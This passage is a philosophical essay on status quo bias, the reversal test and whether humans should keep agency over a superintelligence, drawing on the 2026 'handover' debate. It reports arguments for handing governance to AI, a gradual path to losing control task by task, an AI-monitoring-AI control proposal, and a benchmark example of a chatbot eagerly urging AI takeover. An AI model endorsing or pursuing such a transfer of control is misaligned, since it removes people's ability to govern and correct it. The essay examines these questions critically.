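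Someone who supports a pause because of the danger can clarify her position by saying roughly how much risk she would accept. She may revise the figure if she learns that failure would be worse than she thought. But if she says 1 in 11 today, lowers it to 1 in 100 once researchers reach that level, and then lowers it again to 1 in 1,000, all without learning anything new about the stakes, danger is probably not her main objection.

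## Is it a bias to prefer the world as it is?

A humanist may object to superintelligence simply because she likes the world she lives in and wants to keep it. This is status quo bias in Bostrom and Ord's sense only if she has no good reason for her preference. Experiments show that people often favour what they already have, but not whether they are wrong to do so.

### Mugs, electricity and investments

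Knetsch (1989), in *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, reported one of the simplest demonstrations of status quo bias. Two groups of students filled in a short questionnaire. One group then received decorated mugs as a reward, and the other received large Swiss chocolate bars. Everyone could swap their reward for the other one by raising a card marked "Trade". According to Bostrom and Ord, about 90% of the students kept what they had.

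If it made no difference which reward students already held, about half of them should have swapped, however popular the mugs were. For example, if 70% of the students preferred mugs, then 30% of the mug group and 70% of the chocolate group would have wanted to trade. If the groups were the same size, that is half of all the students.

*Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990) tested whether the trouble of trading could explain reluctance like the students'. The experimenters gave mugs to half of the participants and let people buy and sell. Because the mugs were assigned at random, about half should have changed hands, but the number was always significantly lower. Participants traded tokens with values set by the experimenters as much as economic theory predicts, so the trouble of trading does not explain the shortfall in mug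 trades.

Two decades later, in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, Heffetz and List (2011) examined whether the endowment effect comes from what people expect to own. They treated a mug and a pen alike in every respect except how likely participants were to end up with each.

Bostrom and Ord admit that the students may have grown fond of their mugs, in which case it was sensible to keep them. They think fondness is a less likely explanation for the results of two other studies. In one, researchers asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers who already had much more reliable service than the rest, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the others had. Of those with the less reliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

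Nobody assigned these customers to their groups at random, so other differences may have contributed. For example, a household used to power cuts may own a generator and so have less need of a reliable supply. Still, such differences would have to be large to explain the whole gap.

The other study, by the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser, avoids the problem because the choice was imaginary. Participants read that they had inherited a large sum from a great-uncle, and chose between a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. In some versions, much of the money was already in one of these investments, and the tax and commission on moving it were insignificant. Participants were much more likely to choose an investment when the money was already in it. They are unlikely to have grown attached to imaginary investments, although some may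 have assumed that the great-uncle had chosen well.

This result has mostly held up. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues registered their plans in advance and repeated four of the original scenarios in two experiments, with 311 and 316 American participants. They found strong support for the effect in three scenarios, including the investment one, but not in the fourth.

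One likely source of the effect is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the first programme was described as certain to save 200 people, 72% chose it over a one-third chance of saving everyone. Only 22% chose the same programme when it was described as certain to leave 400 people dead.

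Loss aversion could easily affect opinions about superintelligence. If superintelligence put doctors out of work, people would see a loss, but if nobody built it, they would see the cures it might have found only as missed gains. A humanist can check her own judgment by imagining that the cures already exist and that refusing superintelligence would take them away.

### An experiment on superintelligence

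None of these studies concerns superintelligence, and people's choices about mugs are a poor guide to their views on the future of humanity. A direct test would have to change which world people regard as the existing one while keeping everything else the same.

Researchers could describe two societies with equal health, wealth and safety. In the first, people do their own research with modest tools, and in the second, a superintelligence does most of it. Some participants would choose without being told which society was the status quo. Others would be told that they already lived in the first society, or in the second, and that they could switch without loss or disruption and switch back later. If 50% chose the first society in the neutral version, 70% when they already lived there and 30% when they lived in the second, the status quo would have influenced their choices.

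Participants would still know which world they really live in, so it might help to ask some of them to choose for people on a distant planet. Researchers should also vary whether the superintelligence takes over work that people value or does something nobody did before. Otherwise they could not tell whether participants disliked change itself or losing something in particular. But even a large effect would not show whether the participants had a good reason for their preference.

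### When is the preference rational?

The philosopher Jacob Nebel argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015) that people sometimes have a good reason to prefer the world as it is. He uses "status quo bias" more broadly than Bostrom and Ord, for any tendency, rational or not, to prefer a state of affairs because it is the status quo. He reads the reversal test as a fallible way to detect only the irrational kind. Someone who gives a good reason for her preference passes the test, even if she would have preferred something else had the world been different.

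Nebel first considers subjective theories, under which a preference can be assessed only by how it fits with the person's other preferences. A preference that depended on ignorance could still be faulted under such a theory. But people often favour the status quo even when they know as much about the alternatives, so better information would not always change their minds.

Someone who holds a subjective theory might instead condemn the preference as arbitrary. Nebel tests this idea with the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a man who doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose hours of agony next Tuesday over five minutes of slight pain on another day. His preference seems arbitrary because the day of the week is no reason to mind pain less. But this explanation assumes that people have reasons to avoid pain whatever they want, which subjective theories rule out. Nebel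 concludes that subjective theories provide no plausible grounds for condemning a preference for the status quo either.

On objective theories, such reasons count, so a humanist must identify something about the present that is worth preferring. In another of Nebel's examples, a genie offers to make Britain drive on the right, without accidents or expense, and drivers would wake up with vivid memories of having driven on the right. Many people would say that driving on the left now gives Britain no reason to refuse. A humanist who wanted to keep today's level of machine ability just because it is today's level would be in the same position as someone who turned the genie down.

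Janhonen suggests in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* that the instinct to favour the status quo may be partly adaptive. It probably does protect people who can't predict what a change will bring. But this is mainly a reason for caution, and it is much weaker if we assume that the superintelligence is safe.

### Keeping David

The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen offered a better reason. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends conservatism about value, a bias towards keeping what has value even when something more valuable could replace it. He thinks people can value a thing as the particular thing it is, and not only for how much value it has. They can also value it because of its relation to them, as a bride may value her wedding dress. He also thinks people should accept some things as given, an idea close to Sandel's.

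*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates this with a story about Michelangelo. Suppose he had carved *David* from a unique material and later realised that he could reuse the material to make an even more beautiful statue of Eve. Everyone agrees that *Eve* would be better, and he is certain to succeed. On Cohen's view, he should still keep *David*, because destroying it for a little more beauty would mean treating it as a mere container for beauty.

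Nebel uses Cohen's principle to answer the reversal test. Suppose that either raising or lowering people's intelligence would destroy valuable parts of their existing way of life. Someone then has a reason to oppose both changes, even if she doesn't think the present level of intelligence is ideal. This also answers the argument from coincidence, because people can lose only what exists, so the reason favours the present level whatever it is. Nebel calls this a partial rescue, because the reasons for raising intelligence may still be stronger.

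The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* objects that Cohen's kind of view is status quo bias made into a theory. The mug experiment gives this objection some support. The students kept mugs they had only just received, and few people would say that an ordinary mug deserves preservation for its own sake. If people are reluctant to part with things even when nothing valuable is at stake, their reluctance to lose *David* is weaker evidence that they should keep it.

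A preference for what already exists is harder to dismiss when people are at stake. In the Bible, Satan kills Job's children, and God later gives Job ten more. Nebel points out that Job still has reason to wish that his first children had survived, however good the new ones are. Hardly anyone would call this a bias. It is harder to say whether the same reasoning extends to statues, colleges and ways of life.

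Some philosophers think they can explain Cohen's examples without his principle. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) argues that judgments about his cases fit ordinary views of value equally well, although it describes a new case that favours Cohen. Sass observes in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) that someone who judges actions by their results can explain many of the cases by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value. On this account, *Eve* might be more beautiful than *David* without being more valuable, because nobody has spent centuries admiring her. Pugh and colleagues likewise think it would be much less troubling to destroy a newly finished *Eve* to make something better.

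Which explanation is right matters little for the reversal test. Human ways of life have a long history that a newly built machine lacks, so a humanist could appeal to that history without claiming that the present level of intelligence happens to be ideal.

In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) finds problems with Cohen's version. One concerns All Souls College in Oxford, which Cohen wanted to preserve. Suppose the college admits undergraduates, hosts children's birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock record label, and could then immediately undo all this. Cohen would surely want it to do so. But if the new college has any value of its own, his principle gives a reason to preserve it and no reason to restore the old one.

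Nebel compares two alternatives. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler holds that people have reason to preserve valuable things that they themselves value. They can't be attached to a replacement that doesn't exist yet, so they have reason to keep what they have. Nebel instead proposes protecting valuable beings for whom things can go well or badly, because we have reason to care about their good.

A humanist's case depends on which version she adopts. All three could give a reason to preserve existing people. But a craft or a language has no welfare, so Nebel's version would protect it only for the sake of the people who benefit from it. Scheffler's would protect it as long as somebody valued it. If she thinks human ways of life deserve to survive even if nobody values them any more, she needs something closer to Cohen's.

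### Replacing and adding

Pugh and colleagues give a more everyday example, in which a family has an old, arthritic dog called Jessie. A friend offers them Sally, a puppy who would be livelier and better with the children. Cohen's principle would give the family a reason to refuse if they had to put Jessie down to make room for Sally, but not if they could keep both dogs.

Cohen was suspicious of human enhancement. Even if genetic engineering could eliminate envy, he doubted that he would want to remove all of humanity's bad features. He thought these flaws might be part of what makes human beings the particular creatures we cherish. Pugh and colleagues answer that improving something is different from replacing it. They imagine a man called Charles, whose pathological envy is ruining his marriage. Therapy has failed, so he takes a drug that makes him less envious. His wife still has the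 same husband, and the drug may save a marriage they both value.

Pugh and colleagues also draw on Cohen's remark that he wanted All Souls to remain what it is, though not necessarily exactly as it is. The college has installed plumbing and electricity without losing its character, but it would lose some of that character if someone put up a modern glass tower in the main quad. They conclude that Cohen's view gives reasons to be wary of sudden, radical changes, and perhaps to prefer methods that don't replace parts of the body with synthetic substitutes, but that it gives no sweeping objection to enhancement.

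Building a superintelligence would not in itself alter or replace anyone. If it worked on problems that people had given up on, and they carried on as before, it would add to the world without displacing anything. But an addition can crowd out what was there before. A village cobbler may go out of business when a shoe factory opens, even though nobody has forbidden him to make shoes. If a superintelligence did all the research, young people might stop training as scientists, and a valuable practice could disappear within a generation.

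Replying that nobody had forced the scientists to stop would not be enough. Bader (2013), in a review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, notes that Cohen's conservatism sometimes requires people to preserve a thing, not just refrain from destroying it. The glass tower shows that an addition can also do damage without displacing anything. A humanist can therefore object to some additions, but she has to say what they would spoil.

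In many cases, people could protect what they value without banning superintelligence. A country could keep training human scientists and reserve some problems for them, just as the family could keep feeding Jessie after Sally arrived. Some scientists might feel that their work had become a hobby, which would be a loss if they cared about being needed. But conservatism about value supports a complete ban only if no such arrangement would preserve enough of what people value. A handover comes much closer to replacement, since machines, rather than people, would direct society.

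The principle also gives a reason to want some of what a superintelligence could do. Pugh and colleagues describe Edward, whose father died at 72 regretting the many things he had not done. Edward takes a drug that stops him ageing and gives him 30 more years. If existing people are valuable, a drug like this conserves something of value. A conservative who would protect a statue should want at least as much to keep people alive. She might hope, as Aguirre does, to get the same cures from narrower AI tools, but people who died during the wait would be irreplaceable too.

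### How much gain would be enough?

Cohen accepted that a large enough gain can justify replacing something valuable, although people should still regret the loss. He also thought that justice always outweighs the reason to conserve. If a superintelligence were the only way to end a serious injustice, his own view would favour building it.

Bader puts the condition for replacing one thing with another as

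y − x > Δ(x)

Here x is the value of the existing thing in itself, y is the value of its replacement, and Δ(x) is the extra weight the existing thing gets for being the particular thing it is. If present human ways of life are worth 100 units and have an extra weight of 30, people should refuse to exchange them for something worth 120 but accept something worth 150.

A superintelligence that replaced only part of what exists would need to bring a smaller gain. If it replaced a fifth of those ways of life, the loss would count as 26 units, 20 of value and 6 of extra weight, so it would have to bring more than 26 units to be worthwhile. If it replaced and spoiled nothing, any gain would be enough.

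These numbers are invented, and Cohen did not say how much extra weight a way of life should have. In his example of a statue, the replacement is only somewhat better. His principle is therefore most persuasive against modest improvements, but supporters of superintelligence expect enormous ones. A humanist could insist that no gain would be large enough, but the same claim is hard to believe about other changes. Writing probably displaced some traditions of memorised poetry, and few people think that loss was too great for any benefit of literacy to justify.

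She must also be careful about what she counts as worth keeping. The present contains disease, poverty and oppression as well as friendship and music. Nebel points out that conservatism gives no reason to preserve injustice or harm. He also warns that people may give the principle too much weight and use it to rationalise a preference they would have had anyway.

Bader raises a further problem. After a replacement, the extra weight passes to the new world, so which world people should choose depends on where they start. Suppose there are three possible worlds, worth 100, 120 and 140 units, and whichever one exists gets an extra weight of 30. People who live in the first world should move to the third, which is 40 units better, but not to the second, which is only 20 units better. If they move to the second by mistake, they should stay there, because the third is only 20 units better.

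If people came to live well with a superintelligence, their new way of life would become one of the existing things that Cohen's principle protects, too. A humanist who relied on that principle would then have a reason to keep the arrangement she had opposed. This need not make her inconsistent. A widow who remarries can love her second husband and still have been right to want the first one to live. But although the principle gives people who value the present world a reason to keep it, it doesn't by itself show that people born into a good world with superintelligence ought to want to leave it.

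## Is human agency, rather than intelligence, the thing to preserve?

A humanist can answer the reversal test without defending any feature of the present. She can say that she never thought today's amount of intelligence was ideal, and that she wants to preserve human agency, people's ability to direct their own lives and their common future. People would direct their affairs less well if they became less intelligent, and they might stop directing them altogether if someone built a superintelligence. Her concern for agency therefore explains why she rejects both changes.

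The human share of total ability can serve as a rough measure of agency, provided it credits people with the tools they direct. If h is the ability of people with those tools, and m is the ability of machines that act on their own judgment, then agency is

A = h/(h + m)

Suppose agency is h/(h + m), where h is human ability and m is machine ability. If h is 4 and m is 1, agency is 0.8. If people lose some of their intelligence and h falls to 3, agency falls to 0.75. If h stays at 4 and a superintelligence raises m to 36, agency falls to 0.1. The humanist is right to oppose both changes, even though 4 is not the best level of human ability. If doctors raised h to 9 with m still at 1, agency would rise to 0.9, so she should welcome safe ways of making people more intelligent. If she opposes those too, she has reasons other than preserving agency.

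A defender of the test may ask whether people now have the right amount of agency, but the first difficulty is deciding where a superintelligence belongs in the formula. If people really directed it, its ability would count towards h, and building it would increase their agency enormously. The humanist has to show that its ability would count towards m, or that people would lose something the formula leaves out. Whether she can show this depends on what she means by agency, because a person can control her own life without having any say in how her country is run, and can vote without affecting the result.

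### Deciding one's own life

People exercise the most familiar sort of agency when they choose their work, their friends or their religion. A benevolent superintelligence could leave these choices to them. It might even give them more options, since illness and poverty stop people from doing much of what they want to do.

A superintelligence might also overrule people for their own good. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) describes a view in the AI industry that refusing to hand over control would become irrational, or even unethical, once AI could protect people from harming themselves better than any person could. Supporters cite self-driving cars, saying that once statistics show these are safer, it makes sense for people to drive far less, if at all. A ban on human driving would take away fairly little freedom, and elected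 governments already require seat belts. A machine that also forbade mountaineering and unwise marriages would take away much more. But if people's well-being includes the freedom to make their own mistakes, a machine that acted for their well-being would mostly preserve that freedom.

People can also stop deciding things without anyone overruling them. The writer Jack Despain Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, complains that he keeps finding the phrasing of Anthropic's model Claude in conference slides, videos and emails, where he had hoped to hear a person. He does not want to outsource his mind to a machine. The people who made those slides chose to use Claude, so they lost no freedom, but someone who asked a machine what to think about everything would hardly be directing her own life. A superintelligence would make that easier without making it compulsory.

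### Governing together

Citizens govern themselves when they argue about shared laws and aims, vote on them, and can change their minds. Permanently handing these decisions to AI would end self-government by definition, however much freedom people kept in their personal lives.

Two of Teslo's worries concern human agency. She worries about democracy after a handover to AI, when a parliament could still meet but could settle only what the AI left to it. She also worries about consent to the handover itself, which a few companies could bring about without most of humanity ever agreeing to it.

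A referendum may not meet the objection about consent. Suppose 60% of the world's adults voted for a handover. The other 40% would lose their share in government, and so would everyone born later. Ordinary elections also bind the losers and children too young to vote, but the losers can try again in a few years and the children can vote when they grow up. If the handover was permanent, neither group would be able to vote on anything important.

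A superintelligence that only gave advice would not remove people's self-government but might reduce it, depending on how often they felt able to refuse the advice.

### Making a difference

A person makes a difference when things would have turned out otherwise without her. This is the kind of agency that a benevolent superintelligence threatens most, because it could remove that agency without ruling anyone. Suppose a nurse saves ten patients a year who would otherwise have died. If a superintelligence watched over her ward and would save those ten whenever she failed, her work would no longer affect whether they lived, however well she did it.

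Teslo's question about how people would remain useful to one another is mainly about this loss. In medicine, science and engineering, the loss could be nearly complete. Friendship and family life would suffer less, because people often want a particular person, such as a father at his daughter's school play, and not just someone who does the job well.

Being necessary to a result is not quite enough either. Zhou describes a friend who used Claude to optimise an automated run through *Pokémon Blue*. The friend had never run the game before, but he set a world record within a couple of days. The record would not exist without him, yet he supplied little of the skill. If people's part in every achievement shrank to asking for it, they would still make a difference in a sense, but probably not the sense humanists care about.

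A defender could point out that most people already make little difference to how the world turns out. One voter among ten million almost never changes the result of an election, and most scientists' discoveries would have come a little later from someone else. This is true of individuals, but humanity as a whole now makes a large difference to its own future, because nobody else is deciding it.

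Some evidence suggests that people would mind losing these things. *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026) mentions a recent poll in which a large majority rejected a blissful life as well-kept pets of AI, which would do nearly all the work and make nearly all the decisions. But the question combined work, decisions and the unflattering word "pets", so the answers do not show which of them people objected to.

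### What "human-scale" adds

Someone can have the right to decide a matter without being able to understand it. Humanists who speak of human-scale agency mean agency over affairs whose size, speed and complexity human minds can follow. Suppose an AI administration made a million decisions a day, and each of the 500 members of a parliament could review 20. Together they would review 10,000, or 1%, while keeping the legal power to overturn every decision.

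Size and speed alone might be manageable, since members of parliament could check a random sample of the machine's decisions, as auditors do with a company's accounts. But sampling helps only if they can tell a good decision from a bad one. If each decision rested on reasoning that no human could follow, reviewing all million would be little better than reviewing 1%.

*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari on a danger of this kind. His biggest fear is that in five, ten or twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science. Nobody understands all of finance now either but, as with refrigerators, most of its parts are understood by somebody who can explain them.

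The human-scale condition matters most for self-government. A superintelligence could obey every order from an elected government and still leave it as powerless as Aguirre's fern, because the world had become too complicated for the government to know what to order. In the formula, the machine would then act as part of m, even though it appeared to be part of h. The condition matters less in private life, since someone can choose a career or a husband without understanding the bond market.

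The condition also applies to human institutions. Global finance and some government departments may already be too complicated for the people nominally in charge of them. A humanist who requires human-scale agency therefore cannot object only to machines, and may have to ask for simpler institutions.

### Is government a service?

Supporters of a handover can accept most of this and deny that losing collective self-government would be so bad. In October 2026, Scott Alexander argued in *Against Against Handover* that government is a service, and that people may automate it, like other services, if machines do it better. He was not proposing that AI should replace humanity, a view he calls successionism, as Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*. Under what Alexander calls handoverism, people still put their own interests first but may serve them best by putting aligned AIs in positions of control.

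The comparison with a service is persuasive for much of what governments do. Few people care whether a clerk or a computer works out their tax, as long as the sum is right and they can appeal against it. The same goes for issuing passports and repairing roads. If a machine made fewer mistakes, insisting on human staff would take more of citizens' time and money and give them little in return.

In these cases, though, people have already decided what they want. A plumber may know far better than a householder how to install a bathroom, but the householder decides whether to spend her savings on a bathroom or a holiday. A society deciding how much to spend on the old and how much on the young, or whether to permit assisted dying, is making the householder's kind of decision. It is fairly clear that a better pipe is one that doesn't leak, but somebody has to decide what matters before one aim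 for a society can be called better than another.

Alexander could reply that finding out what people want is also a service. A superintelligence could interview every citizen for hours and learn far more than an election reveals. This would work well where people's wishes fit together, but often they do not. Suppose three citizens rank the possible uses of a budget:

- Anna prefers parks to hospitals, and hospitals to schools.
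- Ben prefers hospitals to schools, and schools to parks.
- Carla prefers schools to parks, and parks to hospitals.

Suppose a superintelligent machine governs three people and must choose between parks, hospitals and schools. Two of them prefer parks to hospitals, two prefer hospitals to schools, and two prefer schools to parks, so whatever the machine chooses, a majority would rather have something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century, and human governments face it too. Even someone who knows people's rankings perfectly can't always tell from them what a society should do, and must then add a judgment of their own. In a democracy, the losers can reopen the question next year, but after a handover of power, the machine would make that judgment every time.

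Zhou thinks the same problem exists inside each person. He describes people, groups and AI systems as coalitions of wills competing for control, so no one has a single will that a machine could carry out for her. He concludes that a permanent peace would mean permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. The conclusion is too strong if it means that nobody with mixed desires can let someone else act for her, because people hire lawyers and doctors all the time, although they can dismiss them if they change their minds.

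Alexander's comparison also leaves out the power to dismiss. A diner who asks the chef to choose her meal can send it back, or eat somewhere else tomorrow. In the version of handover that Alexander calls "God", people would ask the AI to "please arrange the world as you see fit", and would have no alternative if they disliked the result. If citizens could vote the AI out, the arrangement would be much more like a service, but it would no longer be a handover.

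In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for a handover without relying on the comparison. On this view, it is very important to give most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on philosophy and revise their values as a result, once those systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. Such a system might choose a society's aims better than the society would. In 1700, for example, it might have abolished slavery when most governments would not. That is a serious advantage, but it is the traditional argument for a wise ruler, and an AI whose values could move away from those of the people it works for would not be a servant in the usual sense.

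Voters seem to care about more than the quality of their government's decisions. In August 2025, The Washington Times (2025) described the criticism of Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, after he acknowledged using AI, including the objection from some critics that they "didn't vote for ChatGPT". The newspaper argued that voters had never agreed to give policy decisions to an opaque, private tool, even if its suggestions were sound. Voters don't elect a prime minister's human advisers either, and some of the critics may have doubted that the advice was any good. The episode is therefore weak evidence, but the critics would have had no reason to mention votes if government were only a service.

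### The human record

Alexander's condition, that machines must govern better than people do, would not be very demanding. Human governments have started world wars, caused famines and protected slavery. A humanist who prefers such governments to a benevolent superintelligence can seem to care more about a principle than about millions of lives.

Some of this record supports her. Slaves, colonial subjects and victims of dictators suffered under rulers they had not chosen and could not remove, which is a reason to spread power widely and to be wary of any permanent ruler. But this reply is weaker here than in real life, because a superintelligence assumed to be safe would not abuse its power as those rulers did. Self-government also caused some of the harm, since elected governments have fought unjust wars.

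She would do better to admit that people would govern worse in some respects, and say how much worse she is willing to accept. Suppose that, in a country of 50 million, 1,000 more people would die each year under human government than under machine government. Many citizens might accept this, as they accept some deaths for the freedom to drink and to climb mountains. Very few would accept 500,000 more deaths a year, which is 1% of the population. Most people who value self-government probably have a limit between the two, so for them the agency defence depends partly on how much better the machine would be.

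How much people would lose also depends on where they live. A woman under a dictatorship has almost no share in government to lose. If a benevolent superintelligence replaced the dictator and let her speak, travel and worship as she liked, she would gain a great deal of control over her own life, but lose the chance of her country one day becoming a democracy. That chance has value, but she would not be foolish to give it up. Humanists who live in democracies should be careful about refusing the exchange on her behalf.

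### Nobody's plan

By the end of 2026, few leaders of AI companies would defend a handover in public. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, attacked the idea in a Harvard lecture that he later adapted as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said the industry largely accepts that AI will take increasing control of companies and governments because people think this is inevitable, rather than good. He also argued that people in the industry had overestimated how quickly AI would displace workers, since unemployment was much lower than they would have predicted from AI's abilities.

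Teslo, whose essay appeared in November, estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the AI companies favours some version of handover, and that the share is higher among people in core jobs inside them. This is a rough guess based on conversations. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes her as saying that AI reverses Silicon Valley's founding myth, because for the first time the stated goal of a technology is to reduce human agency. That is true of a planned handover, but not of AI in general, which companies mostly sell as a way for people to do more.

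On 25 November, Mills reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also listed earlier remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He had said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and that AI systems might one day lead research and give orders to human scientists. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

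Amodei answered the same day. Castro quotes him as calling it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI, and saying that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which efficient decisions do not justify taking away people's right to govern themselves. Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance* reports that he called government by AI a "terrible idea". Earlier that month, Sam Altman of OpenAI, one of the rivals who had seemed to be criticising him, had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

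*Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders of Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his previous remarks on the subject. This presumably means the remarks that Mills had quoted, since Amodei did cite earlier essays and interviews in which he defended democratic oversight. Mowshowitz, however, finds the disavowal consistent with everything Amodei has said in public. Critics also cite a 2023 Anthropic slide that imagined a "utopia ruled by god in a box", but Mowshowitz doubts that the company had fully approved it, and it is poor evidence of what Amodei believes three years later.

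In his defence, Amodei distinguishes between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is clear in those examples but less clear for an idea in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes an economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He presented this as one possibility and added that the AI's judgments might derive from human values. But deciding who gets what is a large part of politics, so this would be closer to governing society than to completing a task.

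A society could also hand over control to AI one task at a time. Suppose a welfare office lets an AI process claims because it is quicker and fairer than the staff. Later the office lets it draft the eligibility rules because it can predict which rules will work. Eventually ministers let it propose the budget, and they accept its proposals because they can no longer find anything wrong with them. Each step automates a task, and nobody ever votes to be governed by a machine. Amodei seems to see some of this danger. 凤凰网's *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of his post, reports him saying that people may want to do some things themselves even where AI does them better, so that they continue to understand and control important matters.

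Mowshowitz thinks good intentions will not be enough. Not building superintelligent AI is the only plan he knows of that avoids a handover without being at least as bad as one. The alternatives he has seen would either involve something worse or soon fail. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes one alternative in a post Mowshowitz calls excellent for its type. Barak would use AI to monitor other AI and keep aligned systems far enough ahead to contain misaligned ones. But the plan needs a cap on the speed of progress, and Mowshowitz notes that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

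If Mowshowitz is right, the agency defence becomes a reason to refuse superintelligence itself, not only to refuse to be ruled by it. But his claim is about the plans he knows, and he says it would be really good if someone found a better one. The lack of a good plan in December 2026 is a strong reason not to build a superintelligence yet. To argue that one should never be built, a humanist would need to show why no arrangement could keep people in charge.

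### Could people stay in charge?

Machine ability and human agency often grow together. A blind man with a program that reads street signs aloud can go where he likes without a companion, and Aguirre wants much more AI like this. Ball hopes that people will use AI to expand their own abilities without surrendering control to it. This doesn't show that a superintelligence would have the same effect, because the man still knows where he wants to go and notices when the program has misled him.

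*What Success Might Look Like* describes how people might stay in charge of much more powerful systems. Its main character, Alice, owns a company whose AI works in a very complex economy full of other superintelligences. The AIs follow instructions, Alice has meaningful control over hers, and human society controls its own future. Alice cannot follow most of what her company does, but neither can a shareholder today, who can still tell the managers to stop selling tobacco.

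The comparison works as long as Alice can check whether her company has stopped. Her control would be less than human-scale, because she could set aims and see some results but not follow what happened in between. That control might still be enough for self-government if independent AIs reported honestly on what her AI was doing and she could understand their reports.

Competition could undo this arrangement even if every AI obeyed. If Alice thinks for a day before each important decision, she may lose her customers to a company whose AI decides in a second. She would then have to let her own AI decide or go out of business. Ball concedes that he could be wrong for this reason. He said at Harvard that if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human ones, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window". Governments could make every company wait for a human decision,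 but a country that did this might fall behind one that did not, so the rule would probably have to be international.

A superintelligence might also decline to rule. Zhou hopes that if powerful men give a machine control over humanity's future, it might remember what people have written and return that control to humanity. If most people want to govern themselves, a machine that cared about what they wanted would have a good reason to let them. Another of Alexander's versions of handover is called Night Watchman, political theorists' term for a state that protects people from violence and theft and does little else. A machine with only that role could leave most of politics to people.

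A superintelligence would have to decide when to step in. If it prevented every war and famine, people could make only small mistakes, like children whose parents protect them from serious harm. But if it allowed a war it could easily have stopped, the people killed might have preferred to be ruled. Between these extremes, people could keep control of their own lives and most of their power to govern together. Their decisions would matter less than they do now, because the worst ones would no longer have their worst effects, but few humanists would want famines back just to make human decisions matter more.

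The remaining objection is that people would govern themselves only with the machine's permission. An assembly that a king could dissolve at any time, but never does, passes real laws, and its members may go years without thinking about him. They are still less secure than an assembly with no king, and they might avoid debating anything he would dislike. A superintelligence that we assume is safe would never abuse this kind of power, but people would still depend on its permission. They could end that dependence only if they could overrule the machine, and they probably could not if it were as far beyond them as its builders expect.

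## Does the agency defence pass a reversal test of its own?

A defender of superintelligence can also apply the reversal test to human agency. If a humanist thinks handing control to a superintelligence would be bad because people would have less agency, the defender can ask whether it would be good for people to have more agency than they have today. A humanist who says no seems to be claiming that the present amount happens to be best, which is what the defender accused her of claiming about intelligence.

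A version of this accusation appears in *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on whether AI models follow their developers' guidelines. One of its examples is a question about whether it would really be bad if superintelligent AI took control of human affairs. In the answer labelled "Bad", the chatbot eagerly agrees and calls people's attachment to human control "merely irrational status quo bias". That label is fair, if only because the answer recommends transferring power immediately. But the answer labelled "Good" does not rebut the accusation, because it appeals to human autonomy without saying how much of it people ought to have.

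### Wanting more agency

Someone who thinks people have too little agency passes the test, because she isn't defending the status quo. She only has to think that the best amount of agency is higher than the present one, not that more is always better. If citizens had to vote on every pothole, for example, most would gladly give up some of their say to free up time. Sandel passes the test in a similar way, by wanting parents to have less control than they do.

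Her answer commits her to supporting some changes that would increase agency now. She should favour political reforms that give people more say, such as letting tenants help run their building, and she has a reason to welcome safe enhancements of human intelligence. She should also like many AI tools. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux says AI has in many ways increased his agency, because he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to make. He worries that he will accept whatever a model suggests, so he sets out his own ideas before asking it. Aguirre's Tool AI would suit the humanist too, because people would still make the key decisions.

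A humanist who defends agency may reject a particular change because it would cost too much or might backfire. But if she rejects every reform, tool and enhancement that would give people more control, and defends agency only when someone proposes to take it away, it is hard to believe she wants people to have more of it.

The humanist also has to say whose agency she means. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that if some people controlled an AGI powerful enough to dominate humanity, they could take control of everyone else however they preferred. Suppose that 100 people have an equal say in their common affairs, and an obedient superintelligence then lets one of them direct everything. Humans still make every decision, but 99 of them have no say. A humanist who wants each person to have more agency should oppose this as firmly as she opposes a handover to AI.

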